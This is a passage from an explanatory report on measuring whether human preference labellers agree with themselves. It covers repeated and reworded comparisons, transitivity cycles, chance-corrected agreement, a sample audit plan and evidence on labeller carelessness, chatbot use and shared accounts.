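The calculation with p assumes that only chance makes a labeller's answers differ between viewings. But sometimes her opinion changes, which can happen because she has thought more carefully. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) interviewed people about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices. Four participants changed their minds about whether a characteristic was relevant while reasoning about it, as new considerations occurred to them. Others wanted more information and said it might change their initial judgement. If a labeller changed her mind in this way between two viewings, her answers would not match, because she had thought harder about the question.

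People may also change how they decide as they get used to the task. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see which characteristics the person relied on. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the person's models from those sessions agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). About half of the participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on.

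The researchers offer two explanations for this. These people may have been tired, and looked only at whatever mattered most to them to save effort. Or they may have worked out what they thought, as people often do when they start with a complicated view and simplify it with practice. A company should prefer the early choices if they were tired, and the later ones if they had worked out their views. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices over several sessions can't show which explanation is correct for a given person, because nobody recorded why she changed her mind, and they suggest collecting reasons as well.

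Preference labellers could easily change in the same way. In her first week, a labeller might weigh accuracy, tone, length and formatting. By the third week she may have decided that a polite answer with a wrong date is worthless, and judge mostly on accuracy. If the company repeats comparisons from the first week in the third, it will find mismatches wherever tone and accuracy favoured different answers, even though her later labels may well be better.

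People sometimes vary their answers on purpose, too. The economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported in 2017 that a large majority of people in their experiment gave different answers to the same question even when they knew it would be repeated several times in a row. The economists linked this to a deliberate wish to randomise. Randomising can be sensible when the options are hard to rank, much as someone who can't choose between two investments may put some money in each.

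A labeller who recognises a repeat might similarly switch to the other answer because she gave the first one the benefit of the doubt last time. Her choices would then match less often than p² + (1 − p)². If she always alternated, they would never match, and she would score worse than a coin-tosser even though she had read both answers and remembered the comparison. This probably doesn't happen often when the company hides its repeats well, because she has to notice a repeat before she can alternate.

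### When there is no preference to repeat

In all these cases the labeller has some preference, even if it is weak or changing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labels often don't reflect any preference, and they distinguish four things a label may contain.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies because the task requires it. The idea goes back to Converse, who used it to explain why people's political answers changed so much between interviews. Survey researchers later found that the distribution of answers changes a lot when people can say "I don't know".

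A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations are prominent. Psychologists have many examples. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, and they sometimes choose A over B but then give B the higher score. They care about the things they are weighing but have no fixed view of how to weigh them.

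*Measurement artefacts* come from a fault in the process, such as a labeller misunderstanding the task. A label may also reflect a *genuine preference*, which can still be unsettled.

To see which of these explains real contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points.

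They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. One person wrote "Hello", and the chatbot replied with a friendly greeting and an offer of help. She scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It's hard to think of an opinion about a greeting that would lead to all three scores.

Another 14 cases (32%) were classified as constructed preferences. In one, a chatbot declined to take a side on whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same labeller scored this answer 87 the first time and 54 the second. She may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second, and both views are reasonable.

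Four cases (9%) were measurement artefacts. In one, the chatbot had just repeated the user's question, and the labeller scored this 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, which suggests that she hadn't read it properly when she gave it 47. The remaining case (2%) reflected a genuine but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

These percentages describe only contradictions, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their differing scores. The 57% is therefore not the share of all PRISM scores that are non-attitudes, and the 44 cases can't be used to calculate a self-agreement rate. An earlier step in the analysis gives a rough sense of scale. It covered 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to near-identical material, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%).

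The researchers also classified the contradictions themselves, which took judgement. They report that all 18 contradictions about greetings and other generic content were non-attitudes, and that none of those about subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. This is limited support for the scheme because the result partly follows from their method. They used the type of content to help decide what counted as a non-attitude, although they stress that they didn't apply it mechanically. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce exactly the same scores, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

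A rater's scores can also change while her preferences stay the same. In a bad mood, she may give everything 20 points less and still rank the answers in the same order. The fall from 87 to 54 for the answer about Kanye West would reverse a comparison only if the rater would have scored the rival answer somewhere in between. Scores can also depend on the other answers on the screen. A plain greeting may look perfect next to a garbled one and dull next to a witty one, so if PRISM's raters saw several answers at once, some of the apparent contradictions may be accurate reports of different comparisons. The earlier conversation could matter too. In one case, a chatbot agreed to change the subject during a discussion of slavery, which could be tactful or evasive depending on what people had said before. The researchers matched cases by prompt, answer and model, but not by the preceding conversation.

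A careful labeller can have no preference at all. Suppose a company shows her two equally polite replies to "Hello" and requires her to pick one. She reads both, finds no difference that matters and clicks on one of them. For her, p is 0.5 and δ is 1, so repeating this comparison can't reveal anything about how carefully she works. An option to mark the replies as equally good would at least let her report that she has no preference.

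Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether people respond to meaning or to wording. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts in it that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, a person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

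Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as constructed preferences that follow surface wording, and some probably are. But a rating of 0 for sabotaging a reactor seems at least as likely to come from a misread prompt, which would make it an artefact by their own definition.

The pairs aren't fully equivalent either. Two prompts ask how to take an app apart to find its security weaknesses. One mentions a researcher who doesn't intend to exploit them, while the other asks for detailed steps without that reassurance. For a different pair, about self-injury, the researchers treated a stated safety purpose as a reason to expect a lower harm rating. By that standard, a labeller could reasonably rate the more reassuring security prompt modestly lower, but that wouldn't explain the person who rated it 93 and the other one 12.

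Four further pairs did differ in meaning, and Ghafouri and colleagues decided in advance which prompt in each pair people should consider more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, the person rated the other prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. It's hard to attribute this to different ways of weighing the same considerations, because the second request is at least as bad under any of them.

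These figures come from seven pairs of prompts, so they depend heavily on which prompts the researchers happened to find. A small additional survey had similar results. About 13% of its participants gave inconsistent scores to reworded prompts that meant the same thing.

### Were they just not paying attention?

Many of these cases have a simpler explanation. Perhaps the person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 was just moving the slider to get to the next question, without thinking about greetings. If most contradictions are like this, the company is right in its suspicion and doesn't need a theory of non-attitudes to explain them.

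Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. They add that inconsistency varies with the type of content and the wording, which it shouldn't do if people were simply disengaged. They also found that people's demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics did little or nothing to predict who would be inconsistent.

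This reply is partly convincing, but attention checks are easy to pass. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, the check was a patient who would *lose* years of life from the transplant. Someone can spot that at a glance and still skim everything else. The link with content also doesn't rule out inattention, because people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about slavery.

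The easy comparisons in the kidney study are a better test. Participants matched their own earlier choices on at least 98% of these. Someone who clicks at random matches half the time, so the participants can't have clicked at random on more than about 4% of them. If they were equally careful on the controversial comparisons, even when the choice was difficult, random clicking would have produced mismatches on at most 2% of those. The actual rate was about 20%, so under that assumption inattention would account for no more than a tenth of the contradictions.

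Response times suggest that haste didn't cause the contradictions. On each of the three controversial comparisons, people took a median of eight seconds when they departed from their usual answer and six seconds when they gave it. Excluding quick answers didn't improve consistency either. People gave their usual answer 93.1% of the time across all the repeated comparisons, and 92.1% of the time when the researchers counted only answers that took at least nine seconds.

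Accidentally choosing the wrong patient can't explain many of the contradictions either. After each choice, participants saw which patient was about to receive the kidney and could go back. On the repeated comparisons, they went back less than 2% of the time, including on the controversial ones.

Slow answers don't prove that somebody is concentrating, since a person who is looking at her phone is slow too. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer were again somewhat less stable. But they also singled out 153 participants who were unstable both in their answers to the repeated comparisons and in which characteristics they relied on. This group answered faster than people who were unstable only in their answers. Some of the 153 may have been careless, even though all had passed every attention check.

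Abercrombie and colleagues also found only small differences in self-agreement between their 16 workers. Rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 3 points with 200 texts per person. If carelessness were the main cause of the inconsistency, one would expect careful workers to be far more consistent than careless ones. The small differences fit the view that the texts were hard for everyone. They would also fit a group of equally careless workers, and Abercrombie and colleagues accept that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency. But all 16 had perfect approval ratings on the platform where they worked, which makes general carelessness less likely.

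The people in these studies may be more careful than the average paid labeller. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their second experiment, but only 52 gave enough answers for the analysis. The researchers also excluded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. The remaining participants compared two short lists of facts about patients, 60 times per session. Preference labellers have the same reasons to contradict themselves, and they may also have to compare pairs of thousand-word answers all day for months, which gives them more reason to stop reading.

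## How should the repeated question be built?

How often a careful labeller contradicts herself depends partly on how the company repeats the question. The company has to decide what to change in the repeat, how long to wait, which comparisons to repeat and what counts as the same answer.

### What to change

An exact repeat shows the same prompt with the same two answers in the same positions. Only time has passed, so it gives the cleanest test of stability, but it is also the easiest to recognise. A swapped repeat exchanges the positions of the answers. A labeller who first chose the left-hand answer must now click on the right to be consistent, so the software must record which answer she picked, not just which side. A reworded repeat changes the wording but is meant to keep the meaning. It is harder to recognise, but the rewording may change the question, and then a careful labeller may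 be right to change her choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues define a separate measure for each of the three kinds, calculated as the share of matching answers. For related questions, they use a correlation.

| What the labeller sees | Measure | What a low score suggests, according to Ghafouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Temporal consistency | She has no real opinion |
| Swapped repeat | Order consistency | She makes little effort, or position sways her |
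| Reworded repeat | Framing consistency | She forms her preference on the spot |
| Different items about the same value | Cross-item consistency | She has no coherent view on that value |

These explanations are tentative, because time passes before every repeat. If a labeller changes her answer on a swapped repeat a day later, the new positions may have influenced her, or she may have changed her mind overnight. To separate the two effects, a company can use exact and swapped repeats after the same delay. If its labellers give the same answer on 90% of the exact repeats and 82% of the swapped ones, position accounts for roughly eight percentage points. The same method works for rewording. It requires data from the whole workforce, because a single labeller doesn't see enough repeats.

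Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to combine the measures into one score per labeller. One is to take the lowest, so that any weak result disqualifies her. This is harsh when there are few repeats. Suppose a labeller has a 90% chance of matching her earlier answer on each repeat, and the company tests her with ten exact, ten swapped and ten reworded repeats. She has about a one in five chance of scoring 70% or lower on at least one of the three types.

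### Rewording without changing the question

Writing good paraphrases takes work, so one shortcut is to search the existing prompts for pairs that mean the same thing. To find them, a program turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how similar two lists are. A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PluriHarms this way with a threshold of 0.7 and found seven pairs. One researcher then read the pairs and judged only three to be equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. People rated the second about 23 points more harmful on average, and the researchers had expected a difference in that direction. A company that trusted the threshold and allowed a difference of 15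 points would have penalised many of these people for responding to a real difference between the prompts.

The effect on the overall figures can be large. The researchers counted 36% of the double ratings as inconsistent before sorting the pairs and 12% as strongly inconsistent afterwards, though part of the drop comes from the stricter definition. A higher threshold wouldn't have fixed the search, because no pair in PluriHarms reached 0.8.

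Even a pair that a human reader has approved may not suit every task. In one of the three "equivalent" pairs, the first request was for the degrees common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the second was for where its chief executive went to college. The two requests are about equally harmless, which was what mattered in that study, but they need different answers, so the pair would be useless as a repeated question for somebody comparing answers.

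Deliberate paraphrases are safer, but they still reduce agreement somewhat. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced freelancers rated AI answers under reworded instructions, never seeing the same item twice in a row. The paraphrases were very close, with an average embedding similarity of 0.93, but when people rated whether two versions described the same task, the average was 76 out of 100. The freelancers' ratings were identical 78% of the time. At least three freelancers rated each example, so this figure may reflect disagreement between people as well as changes of mind. The paper also cites an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines lowered chance-corrected agreement between labellers from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the labellers confirmed that the task was the same.

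Small changes in wording can matter because words carry more than one meaning. In a small survey, Ghafouri and colleagues replaced "How much do you like this answer?" with "How much do you prefer this response?" People can only prefer a response to some alternative, and they may imagine different ones. Reworded repeats are therefore more useful for checking whether the instructions are clear than for deciding whether one labeller is careless.

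### Three linked comparisons

A company can also test consistency without repeating a question, using the transitivity check that Amidei proposed. If a labeller compares three answers to one prompt in pairs and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three answers fits her choices.

Comparing three answers in pairs takes three comparisons with two possible results each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. Six of these match the six ways to rank the answers. The other two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. A labeller who chooses by coin toss is equally likely to produce any of the eight, so on average she creates a cycle in one triple out of four.

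Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, based a test of consistency on the number of cycles in a person's choices. Iida mentions the test's use in sensory testing, but finds it difficult to apply where people may declare a tie, and proposes a modified version.

One mistake can create several cycles, so the number of cycles can overstate the number of mistakes. Suppose a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and her choices fit this ranking except that she once picks D over A. That mistake creates a cycle in two of the four possible triples (A, B, D and A, C, D). Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, says that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting cycles in triples.

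Cycles are also a weaker test than repeats. A labeller who answers by coin toss has about a 6% chance of completing ten triples without a cycle, but only about a one in a thousand chance of completing ten repeats without a mismatch. The ten triples require thirty comparisons, although the company can use all thirty labels for training.

Careful labellers produce cycles too. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* describes earlier research that linked cycles to how close the compared objects are. That study used questionnaires of 190 comparisons to cover every pair among 20 objects, so checking every triple soon requires a lot of labelling. The Bradley-Terry model shows how much closeness could matter. If a labeller picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the model implies that she picks A over C about 84% of the time. She then creates a cycle in 15% of such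 triples, which is closer to the coin-tosser's 25% than to zero. She may even have good reasons for a cycle, such as preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A because C is half as long.

### How long to wait

If the repeat comes too soon, the labeller may remember her choice. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) separated repeated sentences by 40 to 60 judgements. They assumed that people were unlikely to remember the sentence or their reaction to it. Single machine-translated sentences are probably easier to forget than a question about a landlord and two long answers to it. Some preference comparisons are also easier to remember than others, so a labeller might recognise a strange prompt after a week but not recognise the fortieth request to shorten an email after ten minutes.

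If a careful labeller remembers and repeats her first choice on a share m of the repeats, and judges the rest afresh, her residual disagreement falls from δ to (1 − m)δ. With δ = 0.4 and m = 0.5, for example, her mismatches fall from 20% to 10%. A labeller who didn't read the comparison the first time has little to remember, so memory can make the two easier to tell apart. But memory also ruins the check as a measure of how stable people's preferences are, and it lets labellers recognise which items are checks.

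A company could measure how often this happens by giving labellers a list of prompts at the end of a batch and asking which ones they saw twice. The list would mix prompts they saw twice, once and never. Their answers about the prompts they saw only once would show how often people claim to recognise a repeat that wasn't there.

If the repeat comes too late, the labeller or the task may have changed. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after a long annotation job to study how their competence developed. In self-consistency monitoring, any labels they changed because they had improved would count against them. Revised instructions cause a similar problem, because a labeller who follows them may have to contradict her earlier choice. The company should discard any pair of viewings with a revision in between.

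Existing studies don't show how self-agreement changes with delay, because their tasks differ too much to compare. Self-agreement was 68% after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and 74% after two weeks in Abercrombie and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show that waiting makes people more consistent. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored images again after five months. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at 0.79 on average, compared with 0.67 between different people, so personal differences can evidently last for months, at least in judgements of pictures. Keswani and colleagues' kidney study varied the gap within one task and found that the similarity of people's ways of deciding declined only weakly as the gap grew.

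Delay can also distort comparisons between labellers. Shvets attributes part of the gap in self-agreement between a human reader and language models to timing, since the human's attempts were months apart and the models' were almost simultaneous. Similarly, a labeller who sees repeated questions after an hour has an advantage over one who sees them after two weeks.

### Which comparisons to repeat

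Repeating randomly chosen questions estimates how consistent a labeller is across all her work, including close calls. Repeating questions where one answer is obviously better is a faster way to catch people who don't read, because careful labellers rarely contradict themselves on these. But these repeats don't measure consistency on hard comparisons, and a labeller who reads only the easy comparisons would do well on them.

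To get clear-cut comparisons, the company can reuse ones on which several earlier labellers all agreed, or create them by damaging one of the answers. It shouldn't rely on the labeller's own "much better" ratings, because someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" will choose one of the two "much better" options two times in five.

Labellers can all get the same repeats, or each can get repeats from their own queue. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which robot actions people consider appropriate, estimates each participant's consistency on the same 20 scenarios. A shared set is fair to people whose ordinary work differs. If one labeller gets medical questions and another gets greetings, random repeats from their own queues will differ in difficulty. But labellers who talk to each other can soon identify a fixed set.

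When everybody's work comes from the same pool, a fixed set of repeats makes scores only slightly more precise. Suppose a quarter of comparisons are close calls with a match rate of 80%, and the rest have a rate of 98%. Fixing the share of close calls among the repeats reduces the variance of a labeller's score by only about 10% compared with a random draw. Most of the variance comes from chance in whether she matches on each item, and fixing the mix doesn't remove that.

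### Ties and graded scales

With more than two options, random choices match less than half the time, so a self-agreement rate means little without the number of options.

Graham and colleagues collected scores on a 100-point slider, including repeats, and then divided the slider into five, four or two categories. Their results show how much the rate depends on the number of categories, even when the people and their judgements are the same.

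| Categories | Same category both times | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.7% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 64.6% | 25% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 50% | 0.70 |

Kappa is a common correction for chance. If r is the observed match rate and c is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (r − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With two options, c is one half and kappa becomes 2r − 1, which the earlier formula uses to estimate commitment. The correction doesn't make the scales equivalent. Kappa still rises from 0.50 to 0.70 in the table because broad categories hide small changes of opinion.

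The chance column assumes that a random clicker chooses every option equally often. If she doesn't, the company has to calculate her chance of matching by squaring each option's share and adding the squares. Suppose a labeller clicks at random on a comparison that allows ties, choosing "about the same" 18% of the time and each of the two answers 41% of the time. She matches her earlier choice by chance 0.18² + 0.41² + 0.41² = 37% of the time. If she chooses a tie 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the figure is 44%, and if she always chooses a tie, it is 100%.

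The company should also decide in advance how to score a tie followed by a choice. Counting it as a full mismatch penalizes labellers for small changes on close calls. Excluding such pairs avoids this, but lets a labeller protect her score by marking ties. Counting it as half a match is a reasonable compromise, as long as the company calculates chance agreement by the same rule.

Partial credit can make a scale look better than it is. On a five-point scale, two random scores are identical 20% of the time but within one point of each other 52% of the time. When labellers may select several options, some researchers give credit for overlap. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* uses the Jaccard distance, which compares the number of labels two sets share with the number of distinct labels across both.

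### Two designs in practice

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the study of answer similarity, gave each of its eight raters 33 or 34 ordinary pairs of AI answers and added three kinds of check. Raters saw three of the ordinary pairs again with the positions reversed, two pairs of identical answers, and three pairs that tested whether similar formatting made different answers seem alike. The researchers chose the repeats from at least three levels of similarity and spread the checks through the sequence, which began and ended with ordinary pairs. Raters scored overall similarity in one round and, a day later, scored meaning and form separately.

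Raters gave exactly the same score on 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. No repeat score differed from the original by more than one point. The group's agreement is far above chance, but it is weak evidence about any individual, because someone clicking at random would stay within one point on all three of their repeats 14% of the time.

Memory may explain some of the stability. At least 12 items separated a repeat from its original, but the two rounds together had 82 to 84 items and took about an hour. At that pace, a repeat could appear roughly nine minutes after its original.

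The identical pairs were a better test of each person. Someone clicking at random would give both pairs the maximum score only 4% of the time, and the raters gave the maximum in 46 of 48 judgements. But you can see that two texts are identical without reading either, so these items detect only gross inattention. In preference labelling, identical pairs work only if labellers can report a tie, because otherwise there is no correct response.

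Reversing the positions was convenient here because the similarity of two answers doesn't depend on which is on the left. When the question asks for a preference, repeating it with the answers swapped also exposes anyone who always clicks on the same side.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, asked crowdworkers to score translations on a slider from 0 to 100. Consistency is harder to judge on such a scale because even a very careful person rarely puts a slider in exactly the same place twice, so someone has to decide how close two scores must be to count as consistent.

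The researchers used each worker's own scores to judge whether that worker was reliable. Each task had 100 items, of which 70 were machine translations. The other 30 were each paired with a different one of those 70: ten were exact repeats, ten were deliberately damaged versions, and ten were human translations of the same text. At least 40 items separated the two halves of each pair. To damage a translation, the researchers deleted a phrase if workers were judging meaning, or copied two words to another place in the sentence if they were judging fluency. Workers saw one translation at a time and couldn't go back.

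A careful worker should change her score little on the exact repeats and lower it clearly on the damaged versions. The researchers tested whether her score differences were significantly smaller on the repeats than on the damaged pairs. A worker who clicks at random fails because her two sets of differences look alike. A worker who scores everything 50 fails for the same reason, even though she would agree perfectly with herself on the repeats.

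Many workers failed. Those who passed had completed between 35% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the language and the quality being judged. Graham and colleagues accept that the test may be too strict for some honest workers, and advise against using it alone to decide whom to pay. They refused payment only when they were almost certain that a worker was gaming the system, for instance because the worker's average scores for human, machine and damaged translations were nearly the same.

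A worker may also fail such a test just because there is too little data. In the 2013 study, 13% of workers passed the strictest version, and they had supplied 24% of the judgements. Better workers may have done more tasks, but completing several tasks also produces more pairs to test, which makes it easier to detect that a worker is careful.

Preference labelling could also use damaged items. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B, and later sees A beside a version of B with half its content missing. If she now chooses the damaged B, her two answers are hard to reconcile. If she had preferred B at first, switching to A would be sensible, so the company shouldn't count that as a mismatch.

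### A plan for 500 comparisons

Suppose a labeller has 500 comparisons to do in a five-day week, with no option to declare a tie, and the company can pay for 50 repeats. The company shuffles the 500 beforehand, so that those she does in the first two days are a fair sample of the whole batch. It draws all the repeats from the comparisons she does in those two days.

| Extra items | Number | How the company chooses them | Delay |
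|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 20 | At random | 10 after one day, 10 after three |
| Swapped repeats | 20 | At random | 10 after one day, 10 after three |
| Clear-cut swapped repeats | 10 | A staff member picks pairs in which one answer plainly fails | One to three days |

The ten clear-cut repeats test whether a labeller is reading at all. With a pass mark of nine, a labeller who answers by coin toss passes 1% of the time. A labeller with η = 0.95 and δ = 0.02 fails about 4.5% of the time, so if a labeller fails, somebody should review her work and talk to her before anyone changes her pay.

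The forty random repeats measure her consistency on ordinary work, but not precisely. If her answers match on 34 of them, or 85%, the estimate of η(1 − δ) is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.11. The company should save the result and combine it with results from later batches.

The company splits the repeats between exact and swapped, and between delays of one and three days, to study the workforce as a whole. With 50 labellers, each split gives two groups of 1,000 repeats. The standard error of the difference between two match rates near 85% is then about 1.6 points, so a four-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If labellers repeat their original choices much more often after one day than after three, some are probably remembering them, and the company should use the longer delay.

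The 500 comparisons could also include every pairing of three answers to each of 20 prompts. These would make up 60 of the 500, so they add no work, and each prompt could reveal a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). A labeller choosing at random would create about five cycles. Careful labellers create some too, so the count is better used as supporting evidence than as a pass-or-fail test.

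Reworded repeats should not count toward a labeller's individual score. To check whether its instructions are clear, the company can try two wordings on a separate group.

Finally, three trusted staff members should label the same batch on the same schedule, so the company can measure δ instead of assuming it. If δ is near 0.20, their 120 random repeats will estimate it with a standard error of about 0.05.

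## Which bad labellers does it catch, and which pass?

A labeller can choose consistently for bad reasons. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either one gets a perfect self-agreement rate, while someone who tosses a coin gets a low one. Nobody seems to have measured how different kinds of bad preference labeller score on repeated questions, so the figures in this table come from arithmetic and the descriptions from reasoning about each case.

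| What the labeller does | Exact repeats | Swapped repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and has firm preferences (δ = 0.02) | 99% | 99% |
| Reads carefully and has moderate preferences (δ = 0.64) | 68% | 68% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand answer | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |
| Copies an AI model's choice | Usually high | Usually high |
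| Shares the account with other people | Lower than one person's | Lower than one person's |
| Reads carefully but misunderstands the instructions | High | High |

### Random clicks and favourite sides

Re-asking a question is best at catching labellers who answer at random, as long as careful labellers answer consistently. A careful labeller with only moderate preferences gets a consistency score closer to a random labeller's than to that of someone with firm views.

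A labeller who always clicks left matches her first choice on every exact repeat, because the same answer is on the left both times. She never matches on a swapped repeat, because the other answer is now on the left. If the company uses equal numbers of both kinds and adds up the matches, she gets 50%, like a coin-tosser, so the formula for estimating commitment works for her too. It also works for a labeller who reads 80% of the comparisons, never changes her mind about those, and clicks left on the rest. She matches on all the exact repeats and 80% of the swapped ones, or 90% overall. Doubling 0.9 and subtracting 1 gives 0.8, her real commitment level. Exact repeats alone would have given 1, and swapped repeats alone 0.6.

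The company should still look at the two scores separately, because hardly anything else produces 100% on one and 0% on the other. It can also find her without any repeats. If the software shuffles the positions, a careful labeller picks the left-hand answer about half the time, and her share over 500 comparisons will rarely fall outside 45% to 55%. Someone who clicks left without reading on a fifth of the comparisons and reads the rest will pick left about 60% of the time. This count misses a labeller who alternates between left and right, but she matches on only about half of her repeats because her choices have nothing to do with the answers.

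### Rules, chatbots and borrowed accounts

A labeller who always picks the longer answer needs only a glance at each pair. She makes the same choice when the question is repeated a week later or the answers swap sides on the screen, because the same answer is still longer. The commitment formula therefore gives her a higher score than nearly every labeller who reads the answers.

Because her labels follow a rule, they can also reverse a majority that a coin-tosser's labels would only weaken. Suppose 70% of careful labellers prefer the shorter of two answers. If coin-tossers supply 30% of the labels, the shorter answer gets 64% of the total. If people who always pick the longer answer supply that 30%, the shorter one gets 49% and loses.

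A labeller who pastes each comparison into a chatbot and copies its choice will usually match her earlier labels, because a model given the same text twice tends to give the same answer. But some AI judges contradict themselves, which is the subject of Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette*. She would also match less often if the model favoured whichever answer came first and the repeat swapped their order, or if she used a different model for the repeat.

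*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined 928 participants on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit people for paid studies, between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers that looked like the work of an AI or of another person. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, yet their answers to questionnaire scales were *less* internally consistent. Internal consistency measures whether answers to different questions about the same trait fit together, which is different from self-agreement. Perhaps these people used a chatbot where they had to write and clicked carelessly where they didn't. A preference labeller who copied a chatbot on half of her comparisons and tossed a coin on the others would match her own earlier choices about 73% of the time, if the copied choices matched 96% of the time. The company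 might catch her, but mainly because of the coin tosses.

Some accounts have more than one person behind them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI training work, and on similar platforms. Some people try to buy accounts, while others work on somebody else's account and split the pay, usually because the owner lives in a country with higher rates. A worker in Kenya told undercover reporters that an account's Canadian owner gave him half. Another said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Both were advertising their services, so their claims may be inflated. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts.

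Suppose three people share an account equally. Each of them matches their own earlier choices 95% of the time, and any two of them agree with each other 70% of the time. A repeat reaches the person who saw the original one time in three, so the account's self-agreement rate is

(1/3) × 95% + (2/3) × 70% = 78%

With δ = 0.02, this gives an estimated η of 0.58, so three careful people look like one person who clicks at random on about two comparisons in five. The drop disappears if they work in shifts and the repeat comes in the same shift as the original. It also disappears if one person has bought the account and does all the work, since the answers then all come from a single consistent labeller.

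The harm to the data depends on what the company wants. A good physicist in Nairobi who works under a Canadian's name can supply correct judgements about physics, but if the company wants to know what Canadians prefer, the labels are wrong even if they are consistent.

A labeller can fit the table's last row without being dishonest, since someone who misreads "helpful" will misread it the same way on both viewings. A labeller who deliberately favours answers that flatter her political party will be just as consistent, so she can pass too, and she has to read closely to do it. Liu and colleagues mention Hao and Duan (2024), who study labellers who misreport their preferences to influence the result, but their own model leaves such people out. Re-asking detects randomness rather than bad faith, so it can also fail an honest labeller who can't decide.

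### How common is cheating?

A well-known case in paid labelling is a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped to train Google's AI systems. The magazine *Inc.* reported on it in 2025 from internal documents, and Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. Former contractors said that many of the spammers were paid anyway, because supervisors couldn't catch them all, and that some who were caught came back. A former manager said that Scale once put 800 spammers into a single team.

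Scale's spokesperson called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. In that reply, the spokesperson disputed how much spam got through but didn't deny that there was spam to remove.

Much of this was written work, which a company can't check by counting matching clicks. Re-asking would also have been slow, because the company has to wait a day or more before repeating a question so that the labeller doesn't remember her choice, and a spammer who returns under a new name starts with a clean record.

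In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and language models judged whether "they" was singular or plural. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers but still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93. They blame inattention and generally poor labels. The sample is small, and some of the 23 may have been confused rather than careless.

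Most measurements of AI use come from writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used language models. They said it was unclear how far this applied to tasks that suit language models less. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. The 9% from Prolific is lower, but it counts people whom researchers flagged in three particular studies, not people who admitted using language models.

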